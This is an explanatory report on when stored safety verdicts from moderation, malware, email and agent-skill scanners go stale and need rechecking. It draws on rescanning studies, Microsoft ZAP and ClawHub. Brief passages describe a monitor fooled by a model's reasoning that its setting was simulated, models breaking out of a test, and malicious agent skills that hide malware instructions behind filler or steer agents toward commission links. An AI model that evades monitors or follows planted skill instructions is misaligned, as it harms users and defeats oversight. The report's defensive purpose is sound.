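# When to re-evaluate stored AI safety verdicts after detectors improve

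## What is a stored safety verdict, and how does it go out of date?

Online services check enormous numbers of items for safety, including files, emails, web addresses, posts, chatbot conversations and, more recently, the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer. Most of these checks use a *detector*, which is any program or model that assesses whether an item is harmful, such as a virus scanner, spam filter or content classifier. A *monitor* is a detector that checks an AI agent's actions, during the run or afterwards. Checking the same item every time someone opens it would be slow and expensive, so most systems check it once and save the result, which is called a stored safety verdict. The verdict may be a label such as "safe" or "harmful", or a score together with the *threshold*, the level above which the system flags an item.

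A stored verdict stays the same while detectors, rules and sometimes the items themselves change. A verdict is *stale* if the current detector and rules would give the item a different verdict today. *Re-evaluation* means judging an item again, and is called rescanning for files and messages. Old mistakes stay in force without it, but re-evaluating everything takes a lot of resources, so operators need a policy for what to re-evaluate and when.

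### From item to label to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free content-checking service for developers, illustrates the early steps with a single frame from a war film. The detector gives the frame a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm: 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, 0.0000003 for hate. Each score then becomes a true-or-false label. Only violence is labeled true, and the frame as a whole is flagged. OpenAI suggests that developers start from the flag and use the finer results for logs, audit trails and human-review queues. It also mentions acting against accounts that submit flagged content, but advises against treating the scores as an automatic decision to block.

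Suppose a video site saves "violence: true" next to that frame. A week later, the recommendation system skips the film, the advertising system shows no ads beside it, and a staff member reviewing the uploader's account sees one more flagged upload, all without anyone looking at the frame again. The label also holds less information than the score. Graphic violence at 0.38 and hate at 0.0000003 were both saved as "false", so a site that kept only the labels cannot tell that a modest change in the detector could easily flip the first but would hardly affect the second.

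Such reuse is common. When a customer looks up a file with the security company ReversingLabs, the answer is the most recent saved result, and ReversingLabs' *Analysis Rescans* warns that the lookup does not trigger a new scan. According to Google's *Caching*, programs that check web addresses against Google's list of dangerous sites must save earlier answers and reuse them until a set expiry time. Meta also applies a verdict on one image to copies of it. It keeps banks of digital fingerprints of images that its reviewers found to break the rules, and uses them to find and remove copies across Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains that some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan existing posts.

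The information saved with the label also matters. VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, records each engine's name, version and result, along with the date of its latest virus signatures (the patterns it uses to recognise malware). The date lets a later reader see that a clean result came from an engine whose signatures were two years out of date. VirusTotal's *File Analyses* also separates "harmless" from "undetected", which means only that the engine reached no verdict on the file. If a downstream program saves "undetected" as "safe", it records a verdict that no engine gave.

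### Errors and base rates

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes. The number of each that gets stored depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of items that are harmful.

A service might have a million messages, 100 of them harmful. If its detector catches 95 percent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it flags 95 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its "harmful" verdicts are correct, and 5 of the 989,906 messages it marks "safe" are harmful.

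Now suppose a better detector catches 99 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent. Rerunning it on every message cuts the number of false flags by about 5,000 and finds four of the five missed messages. Rechecking the flagged messages means rerunning only about 1 percent of the store, but finding those four means rerunning the other 99 percent. If the new detector's false alarms fall on different messages from the old one's, the rerun will also wrongly flag some messages that had a correct verdict.

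Accuracy also varies by subject. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score of 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flags are correct and what share of harmful material the detector catches across different thresholds. It also depends on how much of the text is harmful, so a test set with a higher share of harmful text than live traffic makes a detector look better than it will be in use.

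A very large store of conversations may contain few real hits, as a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there were no stored verdicts to go out of date. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to test it. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations in the review were potentially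 dual-use. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations it should have.

### Four causes of staleness

**The detector improved.** In September 2024 OpenAI released a moderation model that was more accurate than its predecessor, especially outside English. A threatening post in a language the old model handled badly may therefore carry a "safe" label that the new model would not give. Running the new detector on the stored copy fixes this. VirusTotal routinely offers such rescans for files it already holds, with no second upload, through *Request a file rescan (re-analyze)*. However, the old threshold may not suit the new scores. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, since a score of 0.86 may not mean the same thing in the next version.

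**The rule or threshold changed.** In November 2025 YouTube announced age restrictions for more video-game clips, those that dwell on torture or on mass violence against non-combatants, so older clips of this kind that had been allowed for all ages no longer were. Whether a rerun helps depends on the change. If the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the saved scores are enough. If the rule redefines the category, the old detector will return the old answer until someone updates it to apply the new rule. Rules can also loosen, as when YouTube retired its policies on Covid-19 discussion and on claims that the 2020 US election was stolen. Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) reported that change, which left lifetime bans in place for content the rules now allow.

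**The item changed.** An attacker can email a link to a harmless page, then an hour later replace it with a page that steals passwords. Microsoft's email service can remove messages from mailboxes after delivery, and Microsoft lists "content weaponized after delivery" as one reason for doing so. Rerunning a detector on the stored copy does not help, because the copy contains only the old page or its address. The system has to fetch the live item again, and quickly. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, while the list stored in Chrome refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes, so Google had Chrome check a live list on its servers. OPSWAT's *Can I analyze the same file multiple times?* cautions that reports on the same file may also differ over time because download links go dead. If a file downloads its malicious part, a late scan can therefore find less than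 the first one did, and a new "safe" verdict would be less accurate than the old verdict.

**New information arrived about an unchanged item.** In July 2026 Anthropic found that some cybersecurity tests it had believed to be sealed simulations had live internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of the mock attacks had hit real companies. The *transcripts*, the stored records of what the agents were told, reasoned and did, had not changed. Rerunning a detector on the transcript alone can miss this kind of staleness, because the crucial fact may not be in it. Even when the fact is there, a detector can discount it. Anthropic later found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's own reasoning that the setting was simulated.

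The first and last causes overlap. Cisco's *Retrospective Disposition Changes* describes files that the company's cloud service first classified as clean and then, after receiving new information, as malware, or the reverse. If the new information is a virus signature, it is now part of the detector and a rerun will pick it up. If it concerns the item's surroundings, such as whether a network was live, someone has to supply it alongside the copy. The missing context may simply be other conversations. Anthropic found that a system that reviewed several flagged chats together correctly classified some as harmless talk about current events.

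### Stale verdicts, wrong verdicts and bad decisions

A stale verdict may have been correct when it was made. If a video broke YouTube's Covid-19 rules in 2021, a label saying so was correct under the rules at the time. A verdict can also be wrong without being stale. If the old scanner and the new one both miss the same virus, the "safe" label is wrong, but rerunning the scan with the new one will produce the same label.

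Some verdicts are already wrong when they are stored, before any change in the detector or rules. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that mocked police violence. Sixteen months later Meta removed it automatically because it matched an image in one of the company's banks. The matching system worked as designed, but the cartoon should not have been in the bank. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98 percent of those appeals had succeeded, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta initially rejected this user's appeal, citing a different policy from the one it had used to remove the post, before accepting that the cartoon broke no rule.

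A verdict can be wrong even if the decision behind it was reasonable. A decision should be judged by the evidence that the people or system behind it had at the time, or could have had with reasonable effort. If a mail filter delivers malware that no scanner could yet recognise, it has stored a false "safe" verdict, but delivering the message was still reasonable. It was unreasonable for Meta to leave the cartoon in the bank after some two hundred successful appeals, because it already had the evidence.

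Harder cases fall in between. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. In August, knowing about the gap in its bioweapon filters, it raised its rating of the February risk to low. It wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This fact was new to the people writing the second report, but it had been in the company's own systems all along, so the February rating is harder to excuse than the mail filter's mistake.

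### The damage from each kind of error

An outdated "safe" verdict leaves a dangerous item in circulation, and usually nobody notices. The people at risk do not know the verdict exists, so they cannot appeal it. The correction can also come too late, since relabelling an attachment does little for someone who opened it the day before.

An outdated "harmful" verdict affects a specific person, who has lost a post, a channel or a file they needed. That person often knows about the loss and may complain, so complaints reveal wrong "harmful" verdicts far more readily than wrong "safe" ones. A company that relies on appeals to find its errors will therefore underestimate how many are wrong "safe" verdicts. A late correction can still help, but a political cartoon restored after the debate has moved on has lost much of its point.

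Google's expiry times are one way to trade these off. Its "unsafe" entries typically last a few minutes, so that false positives clear quickly. In its worked example, "safe" entries last an hour, because repeated lookups of popular harmless addresses would otherwise overload the servers. This is a sensible way to handle traffic, but it means a saved "safe" can outlast the malicious page it missed, because most such pages exist only briefly.

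### What a re-evaluation policy has to settle

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) addresses two of the central questions for machine-learning systems in general: which stored items a new model should re-evaluate on a limited budget, and whether a stored answer should change when the new model disagrees with it. The paper takes the arrival of a new model as given and does not go beyond correcting the label. A safety system also has to settle what triggers a re-evaluation and what happens to people and decisions afterwards.

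A new detector or rule can trigger a re-evaluation, but so can other events. Some of Meta's banks have an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of matched images after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review them again. Anthropic began its July 2026 review of old tests because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test.

Updates usually reach only some of the stored verdicts. When a file's verdict changes, Cisco notifies only the systems that asked about that file in the past week. Anyone who last checked the file a month ago won't learn of the change this way.

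A new verdict should not always replace the old one. In *Secure Endpoint flagged Newtonsoft.Json.dll as malicious*, a post by mski7861 on Cisco's support forum, a customer reported that the company's software was trying to quarantine a common programming library on machines where it was already installed. A Cisco employee investigated and ruled the file benign. Träuble and colleagues call a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one a *negative flip*, and they argue that it can do more harm than an equally large improvement does good, because people have come to rely on the correct answers.

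Finally, a platform that changes a verdict has to decide what happens to everything that depended on the old one. When YouTube tightened its rules on game violence, it restricted existing videos but, according to heise's *YouTube tightens rules for game violence and gambling*, did not give their channels strikes, which are formal warnings that count against an account. YouTube has two remedies for people it has already banned. A successful appeal restores the old channel, while the second-chance programme it opened in October 2025 lets some of them start a new channel without their old subscribers.

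## How often do malware verdicts change after the first scan?

The workload of a re-evaluation policy depends on how many stored verdicts a new scan would change. Researchers can count these changes for malware because VirusTotal shows the verdicts of some 70 antivirus engines on the same file and rescans it on request. Single engines change their verdicts often, usually for a day. Verdicts that require two or more engines to agree are much steadier. In a year of daily rescans, about 3 percent of files changed verdict under a two-engine rule. A rarer and more dangerous change occurs when malware passes every engine at first and is flagged only later.

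### How VirusTotal keeps its reports

When a user submits a file, VirusTotal looks for the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, in its records. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), it forwards the file to its partner engines, 71 at the time, only if the hash is new. Otherwise, it returns the stored report, which doesn't change until someone requests a rescan. Salem (2020) listed the lack of regular rescans as one of the service's four main limitations for researchers in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*. Each rescan took about four minutes, and an academic licence allowed 20,000 requests a day.

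Reports can be very old. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) examines 25 million reports from queries made between December 2015 and May 2016, and the earliest scans in them dated from May 2006. New scan results may also take time to appear. Peng, Yang and colleagues found in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (2019) that the service did not immediately show new results for phishing links.

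*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 "skills", which are packages of instructions and files for AI agents. Of these, 233 had a stale VirusTotal status and 1,580 had no result. Because the data is a single snapshot, it cannot show how many of the other 65,640 statuses would change after a rescan.

VirusTotal does not combine the engines' answers into one verdict, so users do that themselves. Most set a threshold and treat a file as malicious if at least that many engines flag it. In a survey of 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018, 82 of the 93 that explained their method used a threshold, and 50 of those 82 required only one engine. All but 11 of the 115 took one snapshot of the results and did not account for later changes.

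### A year of daily rescans

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), who also ran the survey, measured the verdict changes that those papers had ignored. They sampled 14,423 Windows programs that users had first submitted on August 31, 2018. They chose about half from files that at least one engine had flagged that day, and the rest from files that no engine had flagged. They then had VirusTotal rescan each file daily until the end of September 2019 and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines. They lost 18 of the 396 days to technical failures, which left about 342 million verdicts.

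A *flip* is a change of verdict on the same file between two scans. Zhu and colleagues counted 2,571,809 flips, roughly one for every 133 verdicts. About 91 percent of the files had at least one flip. Nearly half of the files had fewer than ten, while one had 1,054. Three engines, AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE, produced about 35 percent of all flips.

Most of the flips, 68 percent of the total, were short-lived noise in which an engine changed its verdict on a file and then changed it back. For example, an engine that passes a file on Monday, flags it on Tuesday and passes it again on Wednesday has made two flips. The changed verdict usually lasted a single day, but some engines went back and forth on a file for longer, in one case for 19 days.

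To find the causes, the study compared each engine's version number and last update date before and after a flip. About 67 percent of flips coincided with an update. In another 15 percent, the engine's version and update date were unchanged, and the study could not explain the flip. About 3 percent happened because VirusTotal runs copies of an engine on several machines and does not update them all at once. One such mismatch, in the CrowdStrike engine, briefly changed the verdicts on 3,739 files. The remaining 15 percent lacked the data needed to assign a cause.

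A flip that coincides with an update is not necessarily a real improvement. There were 1.76 million short-lived flips, but only 0.86 million flips of any kind happened without a recorded update. So at least 0.9 million short-lived flips coincided with an update, which is more than half of all the flips that did. An operator who rescanned everything on the day of an update and saved the results would have stored many verdicts that reversed a day later. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days, which is enough to identify most of these reversals.

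Lasting changes from "clean" to "malicious" outnumbered changes the other way by about 15 to 1. This count treats a file as malicious if it has at least one flag, and it excludes short-lived flips. Of the roughly 7,200 files that began clean, about 1,900 were flagged at some point in the year. Of the roughly 7,200 that began flagged, only about 120 lost all their flags, even temporarily. Some of the new flags may have been false alarms, since nobody had established which of these files were really harmful.

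The engines changed verdicts in every one of the 57 weeks, most often in the first. A file counts as settled once none of the 65 engines changes its verdict again before the end of the study. By that measure, 9 percent of files had settled on the first day, and the figure was still 9 percent by day 50. Removing the short-lived flips raised the first-day figure to 37 percent, but waiting longer added little. When only the five steadiest engines were counted, 88 percent of files were settled from the start and 95 percent by day 77. One of those five, Avast-Mobile, never changed a verdict because it passed every file, including the malware.

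### How a threshold dampens the noise

Combining the engines removed most of the instability, as long as the threshold was neither very low nor very high.

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Files whose combined verdict changed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With a threshold of one, any engine's one-day mistake changes the verdict on an otherwise clean file. Widely recognised malware has a similar problem at a threshold of 50, where its verdict changes whenever a few engines drop out. Between these extremes, one engine often adds a flag as another withdraws one, or the total stays well away from the threshold. Fewer than 10 percent of files changed verdict at any threshold from 2 to 31. At a threshold of two, removing the short-lived flips lowered the share from 3.1 to 1.8 percent. A threshold of one, which 50 of the surveyed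 papers had used, was among the least stable choices.

Engines that flag the same file have not always judged it independently. Six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, gave almost identical sequences of verdicts on about 98 percent of the files. Other engines tended to change a verdict within a week of their competitors. A user who counts each of these engines separately may mistake one company's error for broad agreement.

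A verdict can stay the same and still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues tested accuracy with a second set of 356 files that they already knew to be malicious or harmless. They made 120 new malware files by putting four known ransomware programs through two tools that scramble code to make it hard to analyse. They made 80 harmless files by scrambling two harmless programs the same way, and compiled another 156 harmless programs without scrambling. VirusTotal then rescanned all 356 files daily for 70 to 105 days.

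More engines detected the malware on the last day than on the first. By the end, about three quarters of them detected nearly all the malware scrambled with one tool, but only a quarter did so for the other tool. Results for the harmless files changed little between the first and last day. About three quarters of the engines wrongly flagged at least some of the scrambled harmless files, probably because they treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware. Repeated scanning with the same kind of engine may therefore correct many missed detections but leave false alarms in place.

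When the harmless files were ordinary programs, any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well. When scrambled harmless files were included, only thresholds between about 45 and 55 kept false alarms below 5 percent of all flags, and even these caught only about half of the malware. In the main sample, verdicts changed most often at thresholds that high. So users cannot get verdicts on scrambled files that are both stable and accurate just by changing the threshold. The test used only four ransomware programs, so its percentages may not apply to other malware.

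The main sample was also limited to Windows programs from a single day. The researchers repeated the study with 2,071 Android apps over 46 days and again found that most flips, 61 percent, were short-lived. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) have since measured verdict changes on a far larger scale in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*.

### Malware that every engine missed at first

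The worst case for someone relying on a stored verdict is a file that every engine reported as clean but that turns out to be malware. *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* (2023), by van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues at the IMDEA Software institute and Norton, gives an idea of how often this happens, based on 328 million VirusTotal reports on 235 million files from December 2020 to December 2021. According to IMDEA Software (2023), about 0.3 percent of the files, some 600,000, passed every engine in their first scan but were later flagged by at least four.

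The true share was probably higher. The data contain 328 million reports on 235 million files, so at least 142 million files appear in only one report and could not show a change of verdict. Malware that the first scan missed and nobody submitted again still counts as clean in these figures.

The share also can't be applied directly to an ordinary company's files, because people send VirusTotal files they already suspect. The same study compared its VirusTotal reports with Norton's data from customers' devices. VirusTotal received about one-seventeenth as many files but 16 times as much malware, so the proportion of malware among its files was about 270 times as high. In an ordinary company's store, far fewer verdicts are likely to change from clean to malicious, so an operator would have to rescan many more files to find each change.

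*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent collection of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, which users first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers made sure that every file they suspected to be harmless was rescanned at least 30 days after its first submission, and requested the scan themselves where necessary. They found 6,315 files that no engine had flagged at first but at least five engines flagged on the rescan. No two of the five could come from companies known to share engines, ownership or data, so copied verdicts are less of a concern than in a simple count of engines.

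Joyce and colleagues assembled these files as a hard test for detectors, so the number does not measure how often this happens. It does show that the problem continued after the IMDEA study, and that a second scan a month or more later can find malware that the whole panel missed. Some malware must take even longer to detect, and it would be labelled harmless in the collection if no engine recognised it by the rescan.

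### Detections that engines later lost

Engines also stop detecting malware that they once caught. *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (2014) measured this over 135 days from November 2012. Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues captured 2,185 malware samples with decoy computers on seven networks and repeatedly sent them to VirusTotal, which then ran up to 46 engines. They counted a regression whenever an engine detected a sample one day and missed it the next. Each regression was a negative flip because all the samples were malware.

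Forty of the 46 engines had at least one regression. There were about 29,000 regressions in total, against 8.8 million successful detections, and MicroWorld-eScan accounted for roughly three quarters of them. It lost its detection of the average affected file more than ten times, so it must have regained it between losses. CAT-QuickHeal had 1,663 regressions across 1,643 files, almost all of which it lost just once. A simple count of affected files would make both engines look unreliable, but only MicroWorld-eScan was clearly losing and regaining detections repeatedly, a pattern that scans on consecutive days would reveal.

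Scanners with high overall detection rates can still have regressions. Norman had the second-best rate, missing fewer than one in 2,000 of the samples sent to it, but it had 39 regressions. Comodo, which had the best rate, had none.

Gashi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a vendor's engine might stop detecting malware it once caught. The vendor may delete a signature that also matches harmless files, or merge many specific signatures into a few general ones to speed up scanning. For three engines, regressions tended to fall on days when the engine also renamed the malware it detected, which is consistent with the vendor rewriting its rules. The researchers saw only the engines' output, so they could not confirm this. VirusTotal also ran only the signature-based part of each product, so another part might still have stopped the file on a customer's computer.

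That study is more than a decade old, but detections still fall as well as rise. *LAMDA* (2025) compares earlier and current VirusTotal results for 369,906 malicious Android apps. The number of engines that flagged an app had risen for 53 percent of them, fallen for 16 percent and stayed the same for 30 percent. Older apps were generally more likely to have gained flags, with increases for 91 percent of those from 2013 and 25 percent of those from 2022. Apps from 2017 were an exception, as 48 percent had lost flags and only 36 percent had gained them.

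Many of these changes in the number of flags would not alter a verdict. An app that goes from 20 flags to 30 is malicious under any ordinary threshold. Verdicts are more likely to change for apps near the threshold. *LAMDA* uses a threshold of four, and about 45,000 of its apps, or 12 percent, had exactly four flags. Losing one flag would reverse the verdict on any of these apps.

### Why the best threshold moves

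Salem analysed 100 Android apps from 2019 by hand, ten of them malicious, and collected new VirusTotal scans of them about every two weeks from July to November 2019. In late September, thresholds of three, four and five scanners each caught eight of the ten malicious apps. Six weeks later, a threshold of three caught seven, while four and five each caught six. False alarms had not increased at any of these thresholds, so three, previously tied with the others, was now the best choice. With only ten malicious apps, a change in one app's result moves the detection rate by ten percentage points.

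The main cause was that the set of engines in the reports had changed. One malicious app went from five flags to three after ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus, which had all flagged it, disappeared from its report. Another went from six flags to one after the same three engines and Yandex disappeared. Some of these engines still appeared in the new reports on other apps, and Salem could find no reason for the difference. The combined verdict on an unchanged file can therefore flip even when no engine has changed its own verdict. Anyone who compares two reports needs to check which engines returned a result each time, or a missing result will look like a withdrawn detection.

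The number of flags also depends on the malware's age. Malicious apps in an older hand-checked set typically had 15 to 20 flags, while those from 2019 had about seven. A rule that required half of the engines to agree did better on the older malware but missed much of the new. A researcher who tunes a threshold on well-known samples will tend to set it too high for recent ones, whose first reports are also the most likely to change.

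Many researchers still label an app malicious when a fixed number of engines flag it. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, compares thresholds from one to eight and recommends four, since higher ones make the malicious label more certain but miss much more malware. Salem advises researchers to recalculate the best threshold before each round of labelling by rescanning a set of apps they already know to be malicious or benign. They have to keep adding newly discovered malware to this set and analyse each addition by hand. *Maat* (2020) instead trains a machine-learning model on past reports to learn which engines are currently correct and stable, so the verdict no longer depends on a fixed number of flags.

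## How do email and antivirus systems recheck what they already let through?

Scanners sometimes recognise malware only after letting it through, so email and antivirus companies build products that recheck items they previously allowed. Microsoft's email service rechecks messages for two days after delivery. Other products recheck an item when new signatures arrive, when a saved verdict expires, when someone opens the file, or when an identical copy turns out to be malware. ClawHub, a registry of skills for AI agents, announced daily rescans of all its listings in February 2026, but its documentation no longer mentions them.

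### Zero-hour auto purge

Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge (ZAP) rechecks messages in cloud-hosted mailboxes after the company's mail filter has found nothing wrong and delivered them. As Microsoft updates its spam and malware signatures, ZAP searches messages from the last 48 hours for matches to the new signatures. When it finds a match, its action depends on the new verdict and the customer's settings.

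| New verdict | Messages covered | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Read and unread | Quarantine |
| High-confidence phishing | Read and unread | Quarantine |
| Other phishing | Read and unread | Move to Junk Email |
| Spam | Unread only | Move to Junk Email |

Leaving spam in place after the recipient has read it makes sense, because they have already seen the advertisement and may have chosen to keep it. A malicious attachment, however, can still do damage the second time someone opens it.

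ZAP does not notify recipients when it removes a message from their inbox, even if they have already opened its attachment. Administrators can look up ZAP's actions in Microsoft's security tools, but the mailbox audit log does not record them.

A customer's rules can also stop ZAP from acting. If a company has put a sender on its safe list, ZAP leaves that sender's messages alone even when a new verdict marks them as harmful. Some exceptions start with an administrator reporting a false positive, after which Microsoft can create an entry that allows the sender, file or link. By default, the entry expires 45 days after it was last used. If the administrator was wrong, an entry in regular use can protect a harmful item indefinitely.

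Until mid-2026, ZAP could not act on messages in Outlook's Deleted Items folder, although users could still open them. Outlook moves some messages there without the user deciding to delete them, for example after the user accepts a calendar invitation or reports a message as phishing. Microsoft (2026) announced that ZAP would cover the folder, with a rollout from early June to late July, and added a log field that shows which folder each message came from. ZAP's existing time window still applies.

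### What the 48-hour window misses

ZAP rechecks only the last two days of mail, so its workload doesn't grow with the years of messages stored in the mailboxes. Those two days cover part of the first week, when the engines in Zhu and colleagues' study changed their verdicts most often, but ZAP misses any change after that window.

Suppose a malicious message arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday. If Microsoft releases a matching signature at noon on Tuesday, ZAP removes the message. If the signature comes at noon on Wednesday, the message stays in the mailbox because it is 51 hours old, past ZAP's two-day limit, although other defences may still catch it.

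Splunk, which makes software for analysing security logs, warns in *O365 ZAP Activity Detection* that a user may fall victim before ZAP acts, so even a removal within the window can come too late. If an employee typed a password into a fake login page on Monday morning, removing the message on Tuesday does not get the password back. It does protect colleagues who have not yet opened their copies, and it shows the company that the employee was exposed. Splunk supplies a rule that searches for ZAP's actions every hour and raises the risk score of each affected user, so that a security team can check whether that person clicked the link and reset the password if necessary.

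### Four other triggers

Many antivirus programs keep a record of which files they found clean. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, stores the hashes of clean files in memory and skips any file on that list. When ClamAV loads new signatures, it discards the whole list, because there is no way to tell in advance which files the new signatures will match. The great majority of the discarded results would have stayed the same. The extra work is limited because ClamAV rescans a file only when a program next asks for a scan.

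A web browser's saved answers about dangerous sites have expiry times because the browser cannot detect when Google's list changes. To check an address, the browser computes a hash and sends Google only the first part. Google returns the full hashes of any listed addresses whose hashes begin with that part, and the browser treats the address as unsafe if its full hash is among them. Once the answer expires, the browser has to query Google again, as Google Cloud specifies for its version of the service.

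If no listed address shares the first part of the hash, the current version of Google's service lets the browser extend how long it keeps a "safe" answer, up to 24 hours. Most unsafe sites are gone within ten minutes, so a browser that uses the full extension loses much of the protection that expiry was meant to provide.

Checking an item when it is used avoids having to guess how long a verdict will stay valid. On Linux, ClamAV can delay a program's request to open a file until it has scanned the file. Microsoft's Safe Links checks a link in an email when the recipient clicks it. These checks can catch a harmful message that arrived months ago, long after ZAP has stopped rechecking it, but the user has to wait for the result.

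VirusTotal (2026) has brought checks of this kind to AI agents. Its VT-sentinel plugin for the OpenClaw agent scans files as they appear in the directories the agent uses, and can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs from running. By default, it only looks up the hashes of instruction files, to avoid uploading private prompts. A newly written malicious instruction file would pass this check because VirusTotal has no record of it.

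When Cisco reclassifies a file as malware and alerts the computers that looked it up in the past week, its Secure Endpoint software can quarantine their copies without rescanning them or waiting for someone to open them. The alert works only for exact copies because Cisco identifies files by their hashes, and changing a single byte produces a different hash.

These methods can give different results for the same file. Suppose a malicious attachment arrives on Monday, its first signature appears on Friday, and nobody opens it until the following month. ZAP's window has closed by Friday, but Cisco's alert arrives that day, and a scanner that checks files on opening will stop the attachment the following month. If someone had opened it on Tuesday, the scanner would have let it run, and Friday's alert might have been the first sign that the computer was infected.

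### Searching an archive with a new rule

An investigator who learns something new about an attack may not know which old files to recheck. Retrohunt searches VirusTotal's archive of submitted files for any that match a newly written rule. The rules use YARA, a format for describing files by the text or bytes they contain. For example, an investigator might find that the malware from a break-in contains a misspelled error message and the address of the attacker's server. The investigator could then write a rule that matches any file containing both and run it on the archive.

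Retrohunt runs an analyst's rule on a huge number of files, whereas an ordinary VirusTotal rescan runs dozens of engines on one file. Retrohunt's results can include files that every antivirus engine passed. VirusTotal's record of each file shows when someone first submitted it, which helps the analyst estimate how long the attack has been going on. The analyst can also search the company's logs for the matching files' hashes to find other infected computers.

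A match doesn't prove that a file is malicious, because a rule that is too broad will also match harmless files. VirusTotal therefore lets users first test a rule on a collection of known harmless files. The method also requires the original files. A company that kept only hashes and verdicts could still receive an alert like Cisco's, but it could not search old files for a misspelled error message.

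### Rescanning a registry of agent skills

ClawHub adopted the same approach for skills that people publish for the OpenClaw agent. In early February 2026, security researchers reported hundreds of malicious skills in the registry, and OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill there. Under this plan, ClawHub would look up each skill's hash and upload the whole package if VirusTotal had no AI analysis of it. A Gemini model would then read the instructions and scripts. ClawHub would approve skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) also reported. Unlike ZAP, the plan had no time limit.

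It is unclear whether OpenClaw still runs the daily rescans. In September 2026, its *Security Audits* page described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that did not replace ClawHub's own risk analysis. By late November, OpenClaw had dropped VirusTotal from the page's list of tools behind its audits. Neither version mentioned daily rescans, so a "Pass" on an old listing may be more than a day old.

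ClawHub checks each new version of a skill before publication, according to IT Brief Australia's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Checking each new version can catch the added code, but it does not recheck versions already in the registry when the detector improves.

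Owners could also request a rescan of a skill they believed ClawHub had wrongly flagged, according to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. Like appeals, these requests can correct false positives but will not uncover missed malware.

Frequent rescans don't help if the detector misses the same thing each time. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One of them, "omnicogg", hid an instruction to install malware at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, another security company, had exposed the skill in March, yet VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May. If the daily rescans were running, they had repeated the mistake for weeks. Someone needed to pass JFrog's finding to ClawHub or fix the scanner's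 size limit.

Another of the five, "money-radar", told agents to download a list of financial products from a website before answering any question about money, and to recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The list was not part of the skill's package, so the publisher could change it at any time and rescanning the package would not reveal the change.

Antivirus engines are also poorly suited to many skills, which consist mostly of written instructions. Only about 10 percent of the skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* included code files. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, but this is not an independent test because ClawHub used VirusTotal's results to reach those verdicts.

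In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and then settled their disagreements. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers were looking for more than outright malware. The estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

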